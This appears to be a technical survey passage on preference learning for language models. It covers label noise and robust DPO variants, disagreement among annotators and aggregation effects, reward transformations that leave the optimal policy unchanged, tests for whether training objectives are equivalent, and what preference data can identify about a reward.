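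In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on labels that were flipped depending on features of the answers, such as their length. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. The chosen and rejected answers in HH_Golden are easy to tell apart. The accuracy in the table is the share of clean test pairs that the DPO policy's implied rewards order correctly.

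| DPO result | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: win rate over clean-label DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback: accuracy | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback: win rate over the starting model | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, HH_Golden: accuracy | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
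| HH_Golden: win rate over the starting model | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |

The policy results don't contradict those of Shen and colleagues, because ranking accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward. If flipped labels shrink the reward gap between two answers from 2.94 to 1.21, accuracy stays the same. But a policy trained on the smaller gap shifts less probability to the better answer, much as it would with a larger β. In DPO, the shrinkage affects the policy directly because there is no separate reward model.

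Limited data probably made the losses worse. Luo and colleagues had one label for each of about 20,000 pairs and trained on all of them twice. With so few labels, a network can memorize some of the wrong ones instead of averaging them with the others. Xu and colleagues note that networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit noisy examples later.

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by about 5 points but cut the win rate from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, the win rate recovered when 30% and 40% of the labels were flipped, even though accuracy had fallen almost to chance. In both datasets, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was a poor guide to the quality of the policy's own answers.

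### Losses that correct for flips

If developers know roughly how often labels are wrong, they can build the error rate into the loss. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy's implied reward gives to the recorded label. Ordinary DPO has the loss $-\log q$. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the recorded label with its reverse:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log q - \varepsilon \log(1-q).$$

Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reverse label's loss and rescales:

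$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log q + \varepsilon \log(1-q)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

On average, the rDPO loss equals $\ell_+$, the DPO loss on the correct label. Let $\ell_-$ be the DPO loss on the reversed label. The numerator of the rDPO loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell_+ - \varepsilon\ell_-$ when the label is correct and $(1-\varepsilon)\ell_- - \varepsilon\ell_+$ when it has been flipped. Weighting these by their probabilities, $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and adding them cancels the $\ell_-$ terms and leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)\ell_+$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $\ell_+$.

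Xu and colleagues propose flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which puts the flip formula inside the logarithm:

$$-\log\big((1-2\varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon\big).$$

The losses differ in how strongly a single label pushes the chosen answer up relative to the rejected one. The table gives the strength of that push at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for a label that already fits the policy ($q = 0.9$) and for one that strongly conflicts with it ($q = 0.1$).

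| Loss | Strength of the push | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-q$ | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | $1-q-\varepsilon$ | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| rDPO | $1-q+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| FA-DPO | $(1-q)\,(1-2\varepsilon)q\,/\,\big((1-2\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon\big)$ | 0.07 | 0.21 |

With cDPO, the training update reverses direction once $q$ exceeds 0.8, which keeps the policy from becoming too confident in any one label. But cDPO shrinks the reward gaps a second time instead of undoing the first shrinkage, so a true preference of 95% becomes 77% in the flipped labels and 66% in the fitted policy. rDPO undoes the shrinkage on average, but each wrong label then has a larger effect on the update, so it needs more data. FA-DPO gives little weight to labels that the policy strongly contradicts, on the assumption that they are probably flipped.

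Luo and colleagues gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. Averaged over the three flip rates, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 40.7% against DPO trained on clean labels, compared with 45.3% for rDPO and 36.8% for cDPO, which fits the calculation above. But in Xu and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, cDPO policies won 66–68% of comparisons with the starting model, and rDPO policies won only 55–58%. The two experiments used different kinds of flips, models and judges, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the ranking of cDPO and rDPO.

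Xu and colleagues' version of FA-DPO estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, and a probability above one half reverses the label's effect. On UltraFeedback, its accuracy stayed between 67% and 71% when 10% to 40% of the labels were flipped. The test suited the method because the flips came from a model of the same form with overlapping features.

Luo and colleagues' own method also works pair by pair. It gives every label full weight at first, then reduces the weight of labels that conflict with the partly trained policy. Its policies beat clean-label DPO at every flip rate, with win rates of 53–55%. But the method found only about 30% of the flipped labels and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the clean ones. PLC-DPO, a competing method, did just as well even though it spread its corrections evenly over flipped and clean pairs. Much of the improvement from both methods must therefore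 have come from something other than correcting wrong labels.

It is also hard to tell from a single label whether it is wrong. Luo and colleagues proved that if a label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or not, even someone who knows the true reward gap $d$ will misjudge whether it was flipped with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For a pair with a true preference of 80%, this minimum is 20%.

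### Disagreement that does not cancel

Two label sets can agree on 80% of pairs because a random fifth of the labels in one are wrong, or because one reverses every label on a fifth of the topics. Random errors don't change which side of each pair is favored, but the reversals make the fitted reward backward on exactly those topics, however many labels there are. Xu and colleagues' experiment was closer to the second case, because it reversed the label on every pair whose features scored high enough.

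Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge was or which criterion the judge applied. They proved that the fitted rewards rank answers by their average value to the judges if pairs are sampled evenly and hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and identically distributed across answers. The noise condition fails when some answers divide people much more than others do.

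An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, shows what can then go wrong. Nine tenths of the users slightly prefer answer B to answer A, while the other tenth find B offensive:

| | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of users | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% of users | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 |

A is better on average, but B gets the higher fitted reward because it wins 56% of all comparisons. Each user in the majority picks B 62% of the time, and users in the minority almost never do. If the minority only mildly disliked B and gave it −1, B's average would rise to 0.8, making it the better answer, but its share of the labels would rise only from 56% to 58%. Each label records only which answer won, so the labels lose most of the difference between mild dislike and deep offense.

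Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which saves most users a little time but deprives the others of information they need to afford college.

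With more than two answers, the fitted reward still ranks them by average win rate, provided that judges compare all pairs equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for any kind of hidden context and pointed out that it makes reward fitting equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. Ranking answers by these points gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

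The Borda count can favor a compromise that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest average win rate. It is debatable whether that is a bad result, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

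The result also depends on which other answers are in the dataset, and this is harder to defend. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups of users and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the fitted order of the other two, even with unlimited labels and no change in any user's preferences. Procaccia and colleagues showed that adding near-copies of an answer can also change the fitted rewards substantially. They propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others.

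*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best achievable average utility with what a training method achieves in the worst case. In its model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. If that parameter is 10 and each user gives only one label, any method can fall short of the best average utility by a factor of about 5 in the worst case, because labels reveal little about how strongly people feel. Fitting a single reward can fall short by a factor of about 10. If the policy must also stay close to a reference policy and the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, the worst-case loss has no upper limit. Typical losses may be far smaller.

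Hidden context also arises when developers combine labels that judges gave for different purposes. In Anthropic's data, judges chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each part and a third on both. They checked how often each model gave a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt a higher reward than a safe one, and how well it predicted which answer judges chose as more helpful.

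| Training labels | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined reward model falls between the other two on both measures, even though the harmlessness judges gave a clear signal on their part of the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer, and scored answers by the low end of that range. This penalizes answers on which the two criteria conflict. The better of two versions scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. The researchers did not train policies on any of these rewards.

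### Systematic disagreement in real labels

UltraFeedback rates each answer on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but a popular version of the dataset reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" labels. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) tested which values those labels reflect by scoring 500 random pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose reward models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a safety reward model matched them on only 45.2%.

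Random errors can lower agreement to 50% but not below it, so a true rate of 45.2% would mean that the labels tend to favor the less safe answer. The evidence for that is modest (p = 0.033). Many of the prompts probably raise no safety question, and on those the safety scorer's preferences would be close to arbitrary. The contrast with the general scorers is much clearer. The safety scorer and one of the general scorers are parts of the same model, so a difference in networks can't explain the gap between those two.

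Individual people can also be systematically inconsistent. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded but equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

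Answers from inconsistent raters do not always cancel out in a large sample the way pure noise would. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts, but the researchers did not test whether leaving them out would produce a better reward model.

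The form of the question also affects the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers twice, once by choosing between the two answers and once by rating each answer separately. When choosing directly, two students gave the same verdict 59% of the time, counting "no preference" as a verdict. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings 60% of the time. The difference was somewhat larger in kappa, which was 0.40 between students and 0.50 between a student's own choices and ratings.

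Only about a quarter of the pairs with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other, so the disagreement came more from how the students were asked than from the answers themselves. Collecting more labels in one format would average out the students' careless mistakes, but not the effect of the format.

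## When different rewards have the same optimal policy

Random labeling errors shrink the differences between answers' fitted rewards, and consistent disagreements can reverse them. The effect on behavior depends on the next step, when developers train a policy on those rewards. Some changes alter every reward without changing the optimal policy. But swapping the rewards of two answers can shift a quarter of the policy's probability, even if neither answer is the best one.

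### The best policy for a single prompt

For one prompt, the KL-regularized objective is a sum over possible outputs:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Rafailov and colleagues find the policy that maximizes it by rewriting the bracket. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the bracket equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ divided by $\pi(y)$. The numbers $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not generally add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into probabilities:

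$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the whole objective is

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, adding one point to an output's reward multiplies its odds against any other output by about 2.72.

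Take the three answers from the opening example, with the first judge's rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the reference policy favors C and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The products add up to 2.79, and dividing each one by that sum gives the last column. Training moves A from the least likely answer to the most likely one, but the optimal policy still gives C, the worst answer, 18% of the time.

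### Adding a constant for each prompt

Adding 10 to all three rewards multiplies every product in the table, and therefore their sum, by $e^{10}$, so the optimal probabilities do not change. The constant can also differ between prompts. A reward model might add 10 to the reward for every answer to a medical question and subtract 3 from the reward for every poem without changing the optimal policy. The labels would also stay the same, because the offset cancels when judges compare answers to the same prompt.

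If $\beta$ and the reference policy stay fixed, no other change to the reward keeps all the probabilities the same. In the formula behind DPO, the optimal policy determines the reward except for $\beta \log Z$, a single number for each prompt, so two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ only in that number. Rafailov and colleagues also show that each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one for which this number is zero, and DPO implicitly uses that one. In the example, that reward is 0.97 for A, −0.03 for B and −1.03 for C.

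The argument requires the reference policy to give every answer a nonzero probability. If an answer has a reference probability of zero, the optimal policy never produces it, whatever its reward is.

These offsets do not affect the optimal policy, but they can mislead someone who inspects the reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study attempts to remove biases, such as a bias toward long answers, from reward models. They point out that adding a prompt-only offset changes a standard linear measure of how much a reward depends on a feature. If the offset is large on prompts that call for long answers, the reward will appear to increase with length, even if it is never higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. They give a corrected measure that such offsets do not change.

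### Changing the order or the scale

The second judge in the opening example agreed that A was best but preferred C to B. Swapping the rewards for B and C to match that ranking gives optimal probabilities of 0.47 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.43 for C. A is still the most likely answer, but C's probability rises from 0.18 to 0.43. The third judge preferred B to A, and swapping the rewards for A and B instead gives 0.17 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.15 for C.

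Only the third judge's disagreement mattered for a system that always gives the top-ranked answer, but both disagreements lower the average reward by about the same amount when the system samples its answers. Measured by the first judge's rewards, the optimal policy's average is 1.35 with the first judge's labels, 1.04 with the second's and 1.01 with the third's. The second judge's swap lowers the average this much because C was already the reference policy's most likely answer, so giving it one more point takes probability from A as well as from B.

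With a weaker penalty, the two disagreements again have very different effects. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time under the first or second judge's rewards, and B more than 99.9% of the time under the third's. A disagreement about the lower-ranked answers can therefore have a large effect on the policy or almost none, depending on $\beta$, which is unrelated to the labels.

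Doubling the original rewards to 4, 2 and 0 keeps their order but changes the optimal probabilities to 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. The reward enters the formula only as $r/\beta$, so doubling it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ as well restores the original policy.

As Lamparth and colleagues note, two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still lead to different policies. Even the most likely answer can change. Dividing the original rewards by three gives optimal probabilities of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38, which makes C, the answer with the lowest reward, the most likely. The rewards are then too small to offset the higher probability that the reference policy gives C.

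Changing $\beta$ can offset a change in reward scale only if every reward gap changed by the same factor. Random label flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones, so no single change in $\beta$ can offset them. If 20% of labels flip, offsetting the change requires dividing $\beta$ by about 1.8 for a gap that was originally 1.39, but by about 2.4 for one that was 2.94.

Scaling the rewards also changes how often labels conflict, but not which answer is favored more often. A label favors A over B 73% of the time with the original rewards and 88% of the time with the doubled rewards. Two judges who label independently will agree on 61% of their comparisons of A and B if they share the original rewards, and on 79% if they share the doubled rewards. If developers double $\beta$ for the pair with doubled rewards, both pairs lead to the same optimal policy.

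The same ambiguity arises when researchers try to infer people's rewards from their decisions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) assumes that people choose better actions more often but with some randomness. Someone who cares a lot but chooses more randomly can then behave like someone who cares less but chooses more carefully. The data cannot separate the size of the rewards from the amount of randomness, so the paper sets the randomness to 1 and measures rewards in those units.

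### Potential shaping in tasks with several steps

At each step of a task, a robot or software agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, moves to a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. Its return is the sum of these rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, once for every earlier step. The optimal policy has the highest expected return.

Engineers often add rewards for progress so that an agent learns faster, but such bonuses can change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never does. One assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

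$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over a path from $s_0$ through $s_1$ to $s_2$, the shaped return is

$$\big[R_1 + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[R_2 + \gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of $s_1$ cancels, as would that of every intermediate state on a longer path. States that end the task have a potential of zero, so only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains for a finished path. That amount is the same for every path from $s_0$, so it cannot affect which path is best.

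Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* show what goes wrong when an agent is rewarded for progress but not penalized for undoing it. A cyclist moves along a row of states toward a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point with each move. If an engineer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal, a forward move earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1. The cyclist can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip. If the added reward instead comes from potentials that rise by 3 from one state to the next, a backward move loses 4 points and a round trip loses 2, as it did originally. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a bicycle-riding agent was rewarded for driving toward its goal but not penalized for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

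Shaping can also reverse judgments of individual steps. Suppose an agent with a discount of 0.9 can reach a goal directly, for a reward of 1, or by a detour through $s_1$, for rewards of 0 and then 1. If $s_1$ has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, shaping raises the reward for the detour's first step by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, from 0 to 4.5, and lowers the reward for its second step by 5, from 1 to −4.

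| Route | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, original reward | 1 | – | 1 |
| Detour, original reward | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Direct, shaped reward | 1 | – | 1 |
| Detour, shaped reward | 4.5 | −4 | 0.9 |

Judges who compare whole routes prefer the direct one about 52% of the time, whichever reward they use. Judges who see only the first steps prefer the direct route 73% of the time if they use the original reward, but only 3% of the time if they use the shaped reward. Independent labels from one judge of each kind would match on this pair 28% of the time, even though the two rewards have the same optimal policy.

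The judge with the shaped reward credits reaching a state that looks promising. A third judge might look for mistakes. We get a reward for this judge by setting each state's potential to the best return available from it, which is 1 for both the start and $s_1$. The direct step earns 0, the detour's first step earns −0.1 and its second step earns 0, so each reward measures how much return is lost by not taking the best action. People comparing short clips could reasonably use any of these standards. The robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, so their judges faced this ambiguity.

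If all policies start from the same states, shaping subtracts the same amount from each policy's expected return, so it doesn't change any policy's regret. A nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the original one.

The prompt-only offset is shaping in a single-step task. The prompt is the starting state and the answer ends the task, so shaping changes the reward only by $-\Phi(x)$. The uniqueness result also holds for the policies van der Laan and colleagues consider, which maximize expected return plus a bonus for randomness and so give every action some probability. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, another reward leads to the same policy only if it differs from the original by shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

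### The full set of changes that preserve the best actions

A policy that needs only to take the best action in each state allows much more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe every change to a reward that keeps the same set of optimal policies in a given environment. A new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as $R_1$ exactly when there is some function $\Psi$, which gives each state a number, such that

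$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$ and for no others. The expectation is over the next state $S'$, which may depend on chance.

The condition works because $\Psi(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ under $R_2$. Each state has at least one action that is optimal under $R_1$, so the largest value of the left side in each state is $\Psi(s)$. This is the Bellman equation for $R_2$, which only the best available returns satisfy. The actions that reach equality are therefore the best under $R_2$, and the condition requires them to be the best under $R_1$ too. Conversely, if two rewards have the same best actions, the best returns under $R_2$ can serve as $\Psi$.

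In the detour example, let $\Psi$ be 1 at the start and at $s_1$, and 0 at the goal. The two steps that reach the goal must then each have a reward of exactly 1. The reward for the detour's first step can be anything below 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, so both 0.09 and −100 would preserve the optimal policy. The shaped reward satisfies the condition with a different $\Psi$, which is −4 at $s_1$. The limit for the detour's first step is then 4.6, just above its shaped reward of 4.5.

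Changing the reward in this way is guaranteed to be harmless only if the policy is exactly optimal. A policy that takes the detour 1% of the time loses 0.001 points on average under the original reward, but it loses about 1 point if the reward for the detour's first step is −100. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which ones are best.

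Their result is compatible with that of Ng and colleagues, who proved that any change other than shaping and positive scaling can make a different policy optimal. The two results differ in what one knows about the environment. Shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the environment does in response to an action, but the larger set of changes is sure to preserve it only if the probabilities of the next states stay the same.

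When outcomes depend on chance, two rewards can have the same optimal policy but produce different preference labels. Suppose a safe action gives 0 under both rewards, and a risky action leads to one of two equally likely outcomes. The first reward gives 1 for either outcome. The second gives 10 for one outcome and −8 for the other, which also averages 1, so the risky action is optimal under both rewards. Now suppose two judges, one using each reward, compare clips of the safe and risky actions and make no mistakes. The first judge always prefers the risky action. The second prefers the safe action whenever the risky one led to the −8 outcome, so the judges disagree on half the pairs.

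If the chance of the good outcome then falls from 50% to 40%, the risky action's average becomes −0.8 under the second reward and stays at 1 under the first, so the optimal policies now differ. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that two rewards can be equivalent in the training environment yet differ by any amount in their average reward for any action whose outcome probabilities change in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state, as they do here. In the example, the judges' disagreement about clips would have been an early sign of the difference, although it had no effect on the policy in the original environment.

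With a single prompt and no KL penalty, two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they give the same answers the highest reward. Suppose two judges rank nine answers, the largest number that labelers ranked at once for InstructGPT. They choose the same best answer but put the other eight in opposite orders. They agree on only 8 of the 36 pairs, or 22%, but a policy that always gives the best answer behaves the same under either ranking. If they instead disagree only about which of the top two answers is better, they agree on 35 of the 36 pairs, or 97%, but the policy changes.

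### Which equivalent rewards give different labels

Each of these changes preserves something about the policy, but they differ in what they do to the labels.

| Change to the reward | What stays the same | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant for each prompt | The probability of every output | None |
| Multiplying by a positive number | The probability of every output, if β is multiplied by the same number | Same likely winner in each pair, but contrary labels become more or less frequent |
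| Potential shaping | The optimal policy and every policy's regret | None for complete paths from the same start; can reverse labels on clips |
| Redistributing reward among chance outcomes | The optimal policy, if the probabilities of the outcomes do not change | Can reverse labels on clips of what happened |
| Reordering answers below the top | The highest-reward answer | Can reverse any pair that does not include the top answer |

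For a chatbot trained with the standard objective at a fixed $\beta$, only the first row guarantees identical behavior, and it cannot make labels disagree. Suppose two groups of judges each follow the Bradley–Terry model and, on some pair of answers, one group prefers the first answer 70% of the time while the other group prefers it 60% of the time. With unlimited labels, the fitted rewards differ by more than a prompt-only offset. If the reference policy gives both answers some probability, the two optimal policies must also differ.

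Exact equivalence therefore can't explain why Lee and colleagues' AI and human labels led to similar win rates, unless all the disagreement was random. More likely, the two sources also had somewhat different preferences, but the differences had little effect on the policies or didn't show up in the win rates. Training may also have ended before either policy reached its optimum.

Equivalence better explains disagreement about parts of a longer task. Two people who watch a coding agent's first few actions may disagree about whether it should start by writing tests or fixing the bug, because one of them gives early credit for work that will help later. If they agree about the complete attempts, their disagreement about the early actions may be harmless shaping. The labels on the early actions alone can't establish this, because the two people may want different final results.

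### Testing whether two training objectives are the same

A developer can also keep the labels and change the training method. Dozens of alternatives to DPO have appeared, and some of them are the same method in a different notation. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, presents an algorithm called Opal that tests for this. It examines the margin, which is the amount by which a method scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, and reduces the method to a standard form if three conditions hold:

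- The margin is a difference between one score for each answer. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 3, then A must lead C by 5.
- All pairs of answers to the same prompt have the same weight.
- Any further transformation of the margin preserves the order of margins.

Opal also shifts the scores so that they add up to zero, which removes the irrelevant constant for each prompt. Opal counts two methods as equivalent if they reduce to the same form. If a method breaks one of the conditions, Opal produces a numerical example that anyone can check.

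Of the 33 methods Gaikwad examined, 25 reduce to 14 standard forms, and ten of those methods share one form. These ten include DPO and SPPO, which its developers derived from a two-player game.

The ten methods also include cDPO and rDPO, which trained policies with clearly different win rates in the experiments with flipped labels. Two methods are equivalent in Opal's sense if they agree on which answer in each pair should score higher, even if they disagree on how much higher. Because cDPO shrinks the reward gaps, its optimal policy assigns different probabilities from DPO's. Gaikwad's claim that equivalent methods have the same optimum is therefore too strong if the optimum includes those probabilities.

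GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, fails the test because it has no fixed margin for a pair. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their standardized rewards differ by 2.0. Adding answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 to the group reduces that difference to about 0.9.

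Standardizing also cancels rescaling of the reward. If every reward doubles, each reward's distance from the average doubles and so does the standard deviation, so the standardized values stay the same. Doubling the rewards raised A's share from 53% to 80% under the usual objective, but it would not change GRPO's updates if the KL penalty is applied separately from the reward. Whether two rewards are equivalent therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

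Opal cannot compare DPO with PPO, because PPO scores individual outputs and does not use pairs. This is a serious gap, since the two methods can have the same optimum under the KL-regularized objective.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of SimPO, a relative of DPO that works without a reference policy, from an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference policy. The optimal probabilities under this objective are proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on randomness. With $\alpha = 1$, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because there is no longer a reference policy that favors C. SimPO also corrects for answer length and requires the chosen answer to win by a minimum margin, but neither addition follows from the derivation.

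SimPO performs well on fixed sets of labeled pairs, so Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the related objective also works when a model trains on its own new outputs. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The objective quickly led to overoptimization at a learning rate that worked well with the usual KL penalty. In overoptimization, a policy exploits errors in the reward model and its outputs get worse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at much lower learning rates. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a low rate, but it improved about as much without the bonus for randomness.

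Çağatan and Akgün suspect that the fixed dataset and the minimum margin keep SimPO stable, and that online training lacks these protections. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

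## What preference data can and cannot determine about the reward

Preference labels can determine the optimal policy without identifying the judge's exact reward, because many different rewards lead to the same optimal policy. The labels only have to rule out rewards that would lead to a different policy, though sometimes even unlimited labels cannot do this.

### Matching the data to the use

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns the data a judge with that reward would produce. With unlimited data, researchers can find a reward that fits, but they cannot distinguish it from others that would have produced the same data. A data source therefore divides all possible rewards into groups. Rewards can also be grouped by how they will be used. If the aim is to find an optimal policy, rewards with the same optimal policies belong in the same group.

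The data suffice if every group formed by the data lies inside a single group formed by the use. If $f$ gives the data and $g$ gives the result that the researchers want, the condition is

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Suppose a judge ranks answers A, B and C but tells us only the favorite. The six possible rankings then fall into three groups of two, one group for each favorite. Knowing the favorite is enough for a system that always gives the best answer, but not for one that needs a second choice, because the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B are in the same group.

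Processing cannot restore a distinction that the data have lost, but a second data source can if it separates rewards that the first does not. For example, if a judge ranks three answers, learning only the favorite leaves two possible rankings, as does learning only the least favorite, but knowing both answers determines the whole ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that when each source separates some rewards that the other does not, combining them always gives more information about the reward than either alone. They add that most common data sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so combining them may help less than hoped.

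### What comparisons determine in theory

Skalse and colleagues apply this test to judges who compare clips or whole trajectories (complete runs from a starting state) by their return, the sum of discounted rewards. A noiseless judge always prefers the higher return, while a noisy judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and so makes more mistakes when the returns are close. Skalse and colleagues also consider noiseless judges who compare lotteries, which assign probabilities to several trajectories. These judges prefer the lottery with the higher average return. The results assume unlimited labels on every possible pair.

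| What judges compare | What the labels leave open | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips, with noise | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Whole trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Clips, without noise | At least the scale of the rewards; at most everything except the order of single-step rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
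| Whole trajectories, without noise | At least the scale, potential shaping and rewards for unreachable steps | Not always |
| Lotteries, without noise | The scale, potential shaping and rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |

The shaping in the table must give every starting state the same potential, because these judges also compare trajectories that start in different states. A chatbot's judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the reward for each prompt would also leave their labels unchanged.

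The result for noisy clips is very strong, but it depends on unusual comparisons, since the clips can have any length, including zero. For example, if a judge prefers a single step to an empty clip 73% of the time, that step must have a reward of 1. Few people would know how to compare a step with an empty clip.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in a fixed environment, most of this ambiguity does not prevent us from finding an optimal policy. The exception is the ambiguity left by noiseless comparisons, so a judge who never makes a mistake can, surprisingly, provide less information than one who does.

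### A sure outcome or a gamble

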